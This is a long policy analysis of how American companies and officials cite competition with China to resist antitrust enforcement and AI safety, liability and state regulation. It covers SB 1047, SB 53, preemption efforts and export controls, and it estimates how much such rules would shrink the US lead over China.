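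HPE also did not have to prove in court that the merger would help against Huawei. The lawsuit concerned wireless networks for American organisations, but HPE wanted Juniper for its other businesses too. If the advantage over Huawei came from those other businesses, the department could perhaps have preserved it while making HPE sell the wireless business, as the Antitrust Division proposed. HPE replied that separating the businesses was not feasible, and the states did not seriously dispute this.

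Pitts had to review the settlement under the Tunney Act. Congress passed this law in 1974, after a scandal over the Nixon administration's settlement with the conglomerate ITT, to stop judges from simply approving whatever the government had agreed. He approved the settlement on 12 August 2026, although he found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with security officials and that the merger might well reduce competition. If he had rejected it, the department could have lost at trial or dropped the case, and the merger would then have gone ahead with no conditions.

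The act also required him to consider effects on the public generally. Pitts wrote that he had no evidence of any effects beyond those on competition, apart from the states' concerns about good governance and backroom deals. His reasons for approving the settlement therefore did not include the security benefits that HPE had described to the CIA.

California's attorney general said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* that the court had approved the settlement under duress, because the administration had threatened to dismiss the lawsuit. Pitts wrote only that there was a reasonable chance the administration would dismiss it. Legal experts questioned whether the Tunney Act is still an effective check on such deals, according to Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). The states can still challenge the merger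 in their own lawsuit.

### Judges and officials

Chinese competition can also help a company in court without any appeal to security. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta (formerly Facebook), largely because Meta had to compete with YouTube and the then Chinese-owned TikTok. TikTok was one of the Chinese rivals Mark Zuckerberg had warned about, but it helped Meta in this case only as evidence that the company was not a monopoly. The FTC has appealed.

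No judge in the AT&T, Google or HPE cases excused a company or softened a remedy because of a foreign rival. The closest any court came was the pause in the Qualcomm case. Officials were more receptive to the national security argument, which influenced the 1956 settlement with AT&T and the Justice Department's support for Qualcomm, and probably helped HPE.

Officials have also rejected the national security argument, as Baxter did in 1981. On 29 May 2025, eight days after HPE's lobbyist visited the CIA, the Justice Department urged Mehta to reject Google's attempt to avoid antitrust enforcement "under the guise of 'national security'". One important difference between the cases was that intelligence officials backed HPE, while the department told Mehta that nobody but Google supported Google's claims.

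A company with a weak security argument therefore has good reason to take it to officials instead of a judge, because opponents in court can question the people who make the claim. Greene's hearing on a single document revealed that nobody had properly checked AT&T's data. No court tested the claim that HPE's merger would help against Huawei, and the public learned many details of the company's meetings only because the states intervened. A decision not to sue leaves even less of a record, so the argument may have protected other companies without anyone outside the government knowing. Officials may also have heard it many times and sued anyway.

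## How is competition with China used against AI safety and liability rules?

Opponents of AI safety and liability rules argue that the rules would slow the whole American industry while Chinese developers carried on as before. Because the rules apply to many developers at once, opponents do not have to argue, as Facebook did, that one particular company keeps the country ahead.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

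A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach (2026) studied all six hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach grouped statements of one to six lines into themes, looking for assumptions that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up.

Three assumptions recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism". William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed it when he told senators to balance concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia, cautioned them against "the Chinese model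 approach" to regulation and contrasted it with America's historical reliance on markets.

Senators used similar language. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said China wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spoke of the "American way of putting things in place".

Only some of these remarks support the China argument. Gupta described China as overregulated, which contradicts the claim that its developers face less regulation. Coons's worry about values could equally justify regulating American developers or leaving them alone. Leach also counts remarks that don't mention a foreign country, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's request that new laws not stop innovation at smaller companies.

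Leach quotes representative passages without counting how often each theme appeared. The study therefore shows that senators shared some of the industry's language, but not that the language changed anyone's position on a bill. (Its description of who testified is also inconsistent, since one passage counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants.)

The belief that AI is inevitable affected what some senators thought possible. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said he did not think a pause in AI development was going to happen, because companies were in a "gold rush". Leach finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that regulation might stall it. The China argument could reconcile the two claims, because AI might be unstoppable worldwide even if any one country could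 drive it away. Anyone making that argument would still have to show that the particular rule would drive AI away.

Outside these hearings, politicians used competition with China to argue for legislation as well as against it. Abiri cites a technology trade group that told the Senate in 2023 that excessive regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". He also cites Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who warned as he launched a framework for AI legislation in June 2023 that China might overtake the United States and write "the rules of the game for AI".

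### Andreessen's ranking of the risks

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote in an essay the same month, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He argued that the Chinese government sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that use around the world.

According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen accepted that AI would make crime and other harmful acts easier, but thought people could also use it to defend themselves. He called on companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance".

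To decide whether an AI safety rule is worthwhile, a legislator needs to know how much it would change each risk, which a ranking of the risks doesn't show. A mandatory test of whether AI models can help make bioweapons, for example, might greatly reduce that danger and barely affect the contest with China. Such a test can still look reckless if losing to China is ranked as the worst thing that AI could bring about, because any rule that makes that loss slightly more likely can look reckless.

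### California's SB 1047

The first large test of the argument against an AI safety bill came in California in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 1047, which both houses of the legislature passed that August. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of those models. Developers of such models would have had to:

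- protect them against theft and misuse, and be able to shut them down completely;
- write, publish and follow a safety protocol that included testing;
- assess each model before release, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harm meant disasters on the scale of mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

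The bill also let the attorney general sue developers for damages. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the first penalty could be as high as $10 million. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to their customers. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how the developer's safety protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models.

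Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the firm that Andreessen co-founded, objected to the bill in a 14-page letter to Wiener. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. It wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models" and that this made it the worst time to introduce new burdens. It also warned that California could lose developers to other states and countries, including China. Most of the letter argued instead that the bill was vague, would burden start-ups and open-source developers, and violated the Constitution.

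The firm made the claim about China more bluntly to the public in California. It paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Fortune (2024) reported that other opponents made the same claim, although the computer scientist Andrew Ng, a prominent critic of the bill, said there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations". In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of spreading misleading statements about the bill and noted that more than a hundred researchers at leading AI companies supported it.

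The letter's evidence on relocation does little to support the claim about China. Andreessen Horowitz named Apple, HP and Tesla as examples of companies leaving California. They had moved their headquarters or built large facilities in states such as Texas and North Carolina. If an AI developer followed them, California would lose jobs and taxes, but the United States would keep the developer. Andreessen Horowitz named no company that had moved to China to escape American rules. Its better example was Europe, where Apple and Meta had held back AI products because of regulation. That example shows that rules can delay a release in one market, but not that they remove the ability to build the product.

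The bill might have helped the United States stay ahead by requiring developers to defend their models against adversaries with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources", a description that fits government hackers. A foreign company that stole a finished model could avoid much of the cost of developing one. The firm listed the security requirement among the bill's burdens. It also argued that attackers might exploit the shutdown mechanism, a security objection that did not involve China.

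OpenAI cited competition with China in arguing for federal rather than state regulation. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but argued that the federal government should handle questions of national security. It wrote that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China", and worried that engineers would leave California. It supported three federal bills, which it said would back a government AI safety institute, give researchers access to computing power and improve AI education. None of these measures required developers to test models before release, so OpenAI was asking California to give up a binding rule before Congress had a comparable one ready.

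Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation but did not mention China.

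Newsom also disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it rested on evidence. In doing so, he rejected OpenAI's main argument. Nothing in the veto message indicates that competition with China decided the matter, though Newsom may have had reasons he left out, and the industry tended to warn about innovation and China together. Senator Wiener's office replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

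### The companies' requests to the Trump administration

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials had made clear that beating China was a major priority, so companies knew what the administration wanted to hear.

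OpenAI's response, by its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), called the Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the response and found that every policy proposal invoked the rivalry, including those on data centres and the government's own use of AI. Its main funder also pays for work on catastrophic risks, so the funder is a party to the wider debate, but anyone can check the count. The publication also cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

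Lehane listed four Chinese advantages. The Chinese government could quickly gather money, energy, data and talent, and could spread Chinese AI through its overseas infrastructure programme. Chinese companies would also benefit from American state laws and from copyright restrictions in democratic countries. Removing those laws and restrictions would not affect the first two advantages, which may be the larger ones.

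Lehane noted that state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. That figure counts proposals on every aspect of AI, so it is a poor measure of the burden of laws that applied to OpenAI. He argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI therefore proposed that companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on security and testing should be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

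Lehane's copyright request contains a more complete version of the China argument than most. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted. Lehane asked the government to preserve American models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material" and warned of "forfeiting our AI lead" if it did not. He argued that Chinese developers were unlikely to respect other countries' copyright law and probably already had the same data. If so, a restriction would bind only developers in the United States and other democracies, and creators would gain little because Chinese companies would use their work anyway.

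This explains why China would escape the slowdown (premise 4), whereas many speakers simply assert that it would. Lehane did not estimate how large the slowdown would be. If the law required American companies to buy licences, the cost would depend on the price of the licences, and American companies have far more capital than their Chinese competitors. Creators would also gain whatever the American companies paid them, even if Chinese companies paid nothing. In the same document, Lehane accused the Chinese government of treating violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", and proposed measures to protect American chip designs and models from theft. He evidently did not think Chinese disregard for intellectual property was always a reason for Americans to stop enforcing it.

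Google asked for many of the same things but said much less about China. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions, and asked the government to preempt state laws on frontier models. It defended copyright exceptions mainly by arguing that they help science and spare developers long, unpredictable negotiations. The passages on preemption, copyright and export controls do not name China. Google did mention China when discussing patents, warning that foreign companies could use wrongly granted American patents to obstruct American AI.

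The comparison suggests that companies did not need to invoke China to request preemption or copyright relief. Both requests serve a developer's ordinary commercial interests, and Google could explain them in those terms. Amazon, whose response Abiri quotes, wrote even more generally that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served national security. Anthropic, which has described itself as especially concerned with safety, drew a partly different conclusion from the rivalry and asked that the government be able to assess powerful models quickly. Meyer (2025) wrote in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the largest companies all had strong views but did not all want the same things.

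### Liability

OpenAI also cited competition with China to argue against liability. In the March 2025 response, Lehane asked for "liability protections" for companies that joined the voluntary partnership, so that they could work without the uncertainty created by "some state-based liability regimes". The request concerned liability for failing to guard against catastrophic harm, as in SB 1047, not ordinary lawsuits over defective products or injuries to children.

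OpenAI returned to the subject in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). In it, Lehane asked California not to adopt a liability regime that would push small developers out of the state. He wrote that companies in China were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if those laws burdened American competitors with inconsistent standards. He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry.

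Lehane's main request in the letter makes the warning less persuasive. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Lehane wrote that the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and he wanted the state to treat a developer that had signed it as having complied with state law. If OpenAI was willing to accept similar duties in Europe, it presumably did not expect to lose the lead over China because of them. It objected to complying with several overlapping sets of rules, and California could have met that objection by recognising the European code without weakening any requirement.

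The claim about small developers is more plausible, because a start-up is less able to afford lawyers or survive a large judgment. But a state can usually hold a company responsible for harm to its residents wherever the company is based, so leaving California would not necessarily remove the risk. As with SB 1047, a start-up that moved to Texas would also still be an American company.

### The attempts to bar state AI laws

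Overriding state laws would require an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote to OpenAI's March response. The House of Representatives tried to override them in May 2025 by passing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. According to Abiri, supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China.

The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill. The moratorium's history is poor evidence of how well the argument works, because representatives voted on it together with many unrelated measures. It does show that politicians can accept that the country is competing with China and still reject that as a reason for a moratorium. At a Senate hearing the same month, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, said "we want to win against China", and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, used much the same words. Altman, a witness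 at the hearing, wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2023 he had recommended licences for the most capable AI systems.

The moratorium's ten-year length also fitted poorly with the reason for it. Estimates of the American lead range from months to a year or two. The ban on state rules would have outlasted several generations of models, and would have continued even if the United States had pulled far ahead or China had adopted stricter rules. A measure that depended on the rivalry could have included a way to end early.

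The administration then pursued the same aim without Congress. Transformer reports that the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, discouraged state AI rules and called for removing regulatory barriers. Trump went further in an executive order that December, threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements supporting the campaign. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

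An executive order can pressure states but cannot repeal their laws. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft bill that again sought to override state laws through Congress, this time with a three-year limit. States can continue to enforce their own rules unless Congress passes such a bill or a court strikes down a particular law.

*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks warned the same month that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day that DeepSeek released R1. Sacks made a similar argument that month, saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

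R1 suggested that a Chinese competitor was close behind, but not that Biden's order had slowed American companies. DeepSeek's progress could have come from its own engineering, whatever rules its American rivals faced. Those rivals had also kept their lead while the order was in force. In its response to the administration, OpenAI described R1 as "at best on par with several US models".

### Export controls

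Some companies that sell advanced chips cite competition with China to oppose export controls, a form of regulation that reduces American companies' sales. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022. The controls are meant to slow China down, which would widen the American lead, so competition with China seems to justify them more clearly than any other kind of regulation.

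Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train leading AI models, called export controls "misguided" and said America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted stronger controls. Sacks agreed with them while he was in the White House. He thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to develop its own, and said winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack".

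Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached the opposite conclusion and called for tighter controls. He and Nvidia agree that the United States is competing with China in a technology that matters for security (premise 1), but they disagree about what the country is trying to win. Selling chips to China is dangerous if the aim is to build the most capable models first, because China needs those chips to build its own. But if the aim is to supply most of the world's AI, losing the Chinese market to a company such as Huawei is a defeat. The shared premise cannot settle this disagreement. Each company's position also broadly matches its commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the models that Chinese developers train on them.

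OpenAI and Google took positions in between. OpenAI's Lehane wanted to bar China and a few of its allies from American AI but sell more freely to most other countries, and he proposed coordinated bans on Chinese infrastructure such as Huawei's chips. Google, itself a cloud company, asked for "balanced" controls and complained that a rule from the last days of the Biden administration disproportionately burdened American cloud companies.

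Opposing safety rules because America's lead over China is short conflicts somewhat with supporting chip sales that might shorten it further. Sacks could answer that Chinese dependence on American chips is itself a kind of lead. But the United States could keep that lead even if its developers released their models a few months later, so the case against safety testing would be weaker.

Other companies cited competition with China when asking for public money. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post, telling the president, "America Must Win the AI War." He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer notes that Scale received a $249 million contract from the Defense Department in 2022.

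### The proposal to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause the development of advanced systems. The bill is meant to slow American companies, so that effect is not in dispute. The China argument against it depends on whether Chinese developers would stop too, and on whether the danger is great enough to justify an American halt even if they did not.

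Sanders's opponents had invoked China against him before he introduced the bill. Earlier in 2026, he appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reported that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Kelly, of the American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into it". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

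These attacks were about cooperation and data centres, so they are only indirect evidence of how opponents argue against the ban. They also fit awkwardly with the objection that China would not follow American rules. An agreement with China is the obvious remedy for that problem, and Sanders was calling for steps toward one. A critic could reasonably doubt that Beijing would keep such an agreement or that anyone could verify it, but accusing Sanders of associating with Chinese scientists addresses neither doubt.

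It is uncertain what China would do if the United States stopped. Transformer points out that the Chinese government's main plan for AI is about using it throughout the economy and mentions neither superintelligence nor human-level AI. However, the country's latest five-year plan includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said that they want to build it. These companies have much less money than their American competitors. A ban might therefore pose little risk to the United States at first, but the risk would grow if Chinese companies caught up and their government decided to support them.

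American officials have been willing to seek China's agreement when the aim was less regulation. At a G20 meeting in September 2026, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to apply existing laws to AI and write new ones only for novel problems. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported that China had signed up to these "Carolina Principles", though Beijing had not confirmed it. At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, asked governments to establish safety testing for AI.

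## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead in AI?

Whether a safety rule would make the United States lose its lead depends on how long the lead is, how long the rule delays American developers, and whether Chinese developers lose time as well. Most estimates put the lead in 2026 between three and nine months.

### How long is the lead?

Most measurements of the American lead compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This is a rough stand-in for comparing the two countries, because the best American models are closed and the best open-weight ones are Chinese.

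*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the leading open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November and has grown by a day every day since, so the choice of date can change the result by a month or more.

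Other measures of general ability give slightly longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and put the gap at about 4.4 months.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, British and American government testers examined an older Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to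 Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). On Raschka's index, the same model was only 95 days behind at its release.

A model that trails by half a year can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

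The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so those tests probably overstate the ability of weaker models. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his views, the analyst Nathan Lambert likewise thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open-weight models with similar scores. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Three months may therefore be too low, although Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

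Moriarty reported that David Sacks, while warning against overregulation, estimated the US lead over China at six to nine months. Yet that is longer than most of the measured gaps, and a longer lead leaves more room for rules. Sacks was speaking of the lead in general, which may include more than benchmark scores.

Computing power is the main reason to expect a long American lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Scott Alexander estimates in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years.

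The measured gaps are much shorter than that, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways. Abiri points to researchers who change employers and countries, companies that publish their models, and methods that need less computing power. He writes that DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, while American competitors spent roughly $100 million. DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher than $6 million. Alexander doubts that Chinese models are more efficient. He thinks each country quickly picks up or steals the other's advances. Either way, a large advantage in chips gives a shorter lead than its size suggests.

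### What the state laws require and what they cost

The two best-known American laws on frontier AI are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both are narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mainly ask the biggest developers to:

- publish the internal document that sets out what their models may and may not do;
- write a safety policy and publish it;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who report violations of that policy;
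- test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure, help make biological weapons or cause other mass-casualty events;
- tell the government if a model has such an ability, or if something of the kind happens during testing.

SB 53 also makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft. SB 1047 would have required companies to hold back dangerous models, but nothing on this list does.

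Alexander estimates the cost of the tests from the budgets of two non-profit organisations that already run similar ones, METR (about $5 million a year) and Apollo Research (about $15 million). He allows $25 million for a large company because it pays higher salaries. He expected training OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would cost about a thousandth of that, or less.

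He then asked people who work at AI companies whether this seemed right. They told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. Alexander adds another 1 percent for the rules he expects safety advocates to seek next: outside audits and a way for governments to track where chips are. He concludes that if the United States could previously train a model ten times larger than China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times larger.

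If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, and each equal multiple of computing power adds an equal amount of time, then falling from a tenfold to a 9.8-fold advantage shortens the lead by about three to six days.

The weakest part of the estimate is the factor of ten, which comes from informal conversations. Alexander also writes as a member of the safety movement, so he has little reason to look for hidden costs. The percentage also depends on the size of the company. A cost of $250 million is 1 percent of a $25 billion training run but would be 25 percent of a $1 billion one. The laws avoid most of this problem by applying mainly to the largest developers.

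There is little direct evidence yet of the laws' effects. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the American lead has averaged four months since then, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Too much else changed to attribute the increase to the law, and a delay of a few days would not show up in these figures. But if the law were seriously slowing American developers, the lead would probably have shrunk.

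Alexander also argues that the laws might lengthen the lead, because better security makes models harder to steal and modest rules now may prevent an accident that would frighten Congress into passing much stricter ones. He thinks it is too early to know whether the laws will lengthen or shorten the lead overall.

### A worked example

If a rule slows American progress by a fraction *f* for *T* months while China continues at its usual speed, the United States loses about *f* × *T* months of its lead. The percentages below are illustrative. The 10 percent row is included because Alexander concedes that his 1 percent figure might be ten times too low.

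| Rule | Slowdown (*f*) | Duration (*T*) | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing | 2% | 24 months | about half a month |
| Much costlier rules | 10% | 24 months | 2.4 months |
| One-sided pause | 100% | 6 months | 6 months |

Half a month is about a sixth of a three-month lead and an eighteenth of a nine-month one. A 2 percent slowdown would take more than four years to cause a one-month delay, which Mark Zuckerberg warned could be enough to put the lead at risk. A rule would have to slow American progress by 12.5 percent to erase a three-month lead within 24 months, and by 25 percent to erase a six-month lead in that time.

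A pause observed only by American developers would shorten the US lead by a month for every month it lasted. Six months would more than erase the lead Raschka measures and would use up most or all of the lead Sacks estimates. The argument about competition with China is therefore weak against disclosure rules but much stronger against such a pause.

In the formula, the slowdown accumulates. This overstates the loss from disclosure rules, because a 2 percent increase in cost mostly makes each model slightly smaller. On Alexander's figures, the loss would stay at a few days rather than grow to half a month.

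If every model had to spend 30 days in government testing before release, each release would come a month late. The delays would not add up from year to year, because developers could work on the next model while officials tested the last one. Still, a month is about a third of the lead on Raschka's measure, so a compulsory waiting period could shrink the lead much more than a duty to publish a safety policy would. The lead in models that customers can use would shrink more than the lead in research.

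The table may also overstate how much progress a pause would lose. Engineers could keep building data centres and studying existing models during the pause, and might quickly make up some of the lost progress afterwards. But a long pause might drive away investors and researchers, which would set progress back by more than the length of the pause.

In June 2026, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. If all progress had stopped for that long, the formula would put the loss at about a fifth of a three-month lead. But developers can keep training new models while existing ones are offline, so the real loss was probably smaller. Customers may have cared more about losing access for 18 days than about any change in the lead.

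Small delays also add up. Ten rules that each slowed progress by 2 percent would delay it by almost five months over two years. This is the strongest version of the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but it applies only if each law creates new work. If two states require the same safety policy, a company has to write it only once.

Finally, the formula treats every month as equally valuable, which would be wrong if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly.

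### What China requires of its own developers

The example also assumes that regulation does not slow Chinese developers. Sacks made the same assumption in January 2025. In a post that Abiri quotes, he answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether China would restrain its companies as President Biden had.

China was regulating AI by then. Since March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to file details of their systems with the government. Interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023, requiring companies to file their algorithms, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values". The Taipei Times (2024) describes the tests as stringent and says developers must tell the government how they train their algorithms. Regulators added requirements in February 2024, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content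 visibly and in the file's hidden data.

The rules were a substantial burden on companies at first. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators completed the security assessment, Abiri writes. Several estimates put the entire American lead at about the same length. Abiri cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the 2023 measures "quite heavy-handed" and reports that analysts in China feared the rules might slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

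Eleven companies had approval under China's AI measures by early September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect, and regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. Once companies knew what paperwork to submit, most leading models cleared the process within weeks. The government had also softened the measures before adopting them, dropping a general licensing requirement and a demand that output be accurate. Angela Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

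American opinion on this question has shifted. Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023) reported that in May 2023 many people in the industry thought regulation slowed AI development, and so saw China's stricter rules as an advantage for the United States. Beijing saw the rules as a form of industrial policy that would help the public trust AI and therefore use it. Both the American fear of rules at home and the earlier satisfaction with China's rules assume that regulation slows companies down. If it does, China's rules offset part of the disadvantage of American ones.

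The two countries' rules address different dangers, however. The Chinese requirements mostly concern what services tell the public, and the security assessment includes a political test. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* notes that the Chinese government can regulate AI to reflect Xi Jinping's ideas of right and wrong. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned subject may still help someone plan a cyberattack. And because the 2023 measures cover services for the public, they do little to restrain a company that trains a powerful model for its own research. *United States and China are taking opposite approaches to AI* (Cronin, 2023) noted that China did not regulate military uses of AI either, while the United States had detailed rules for military systems and almost none for companies.

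Premise 4, the claim that China would not face a similar slowdown, is therefore wrong if it means that Chinese companies work without rules. It is more defensible if it means that China has no strict test for catastrophic risks. If the United States adopted such a test, Chinese companies would not automatically face the same burden.

That could change. Xi called for strong regulation and oversight at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, though a speech does not bind companies. The public radio station KEDM (2026) reported in July that China was trying to take the lead on standards for evaluating AI, and that the Trump administration, which had promised to leave the industry alone, had begun to vet frontier models for cybersecurity risks. Each government may end up slowing its own developers a little. If China loses a fraction *g* of its progress, the net loss to the United States is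 only (*f* − *g*) × *T*.

### Can regulation help innovation?

Abiri argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, and that the choice between safety and progress is largely an illusion. He relies partly on the law professor Anu Bradford, who studied why Europe trails the United States in technology. She attributes the gap much more to Europe's shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets than to its privacy and competition laws. She accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for smaller companies.

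Bradford's explanation is a good rebuttal to the claim that Europe proves regulation destroys a technology industry, but it does not imply that regulation helps. A country with excellent capital markets could still lose some of its advantage by adopting Europe's rules, even if it kept most of it.

Abiri's best evidence comes from finance. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox", in which companies could test new products under supervision. By his account, participants raised 15 percent more money and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. Selection probably explains much of a larger figure, that companies completing the tests received 6.6 times as much investment as others, because stronger companies are more likely to enter and finish a programme. A sandbox also makes it easier to get a product approved, so companies with no regulator to satisfy would have less to gain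 from one.

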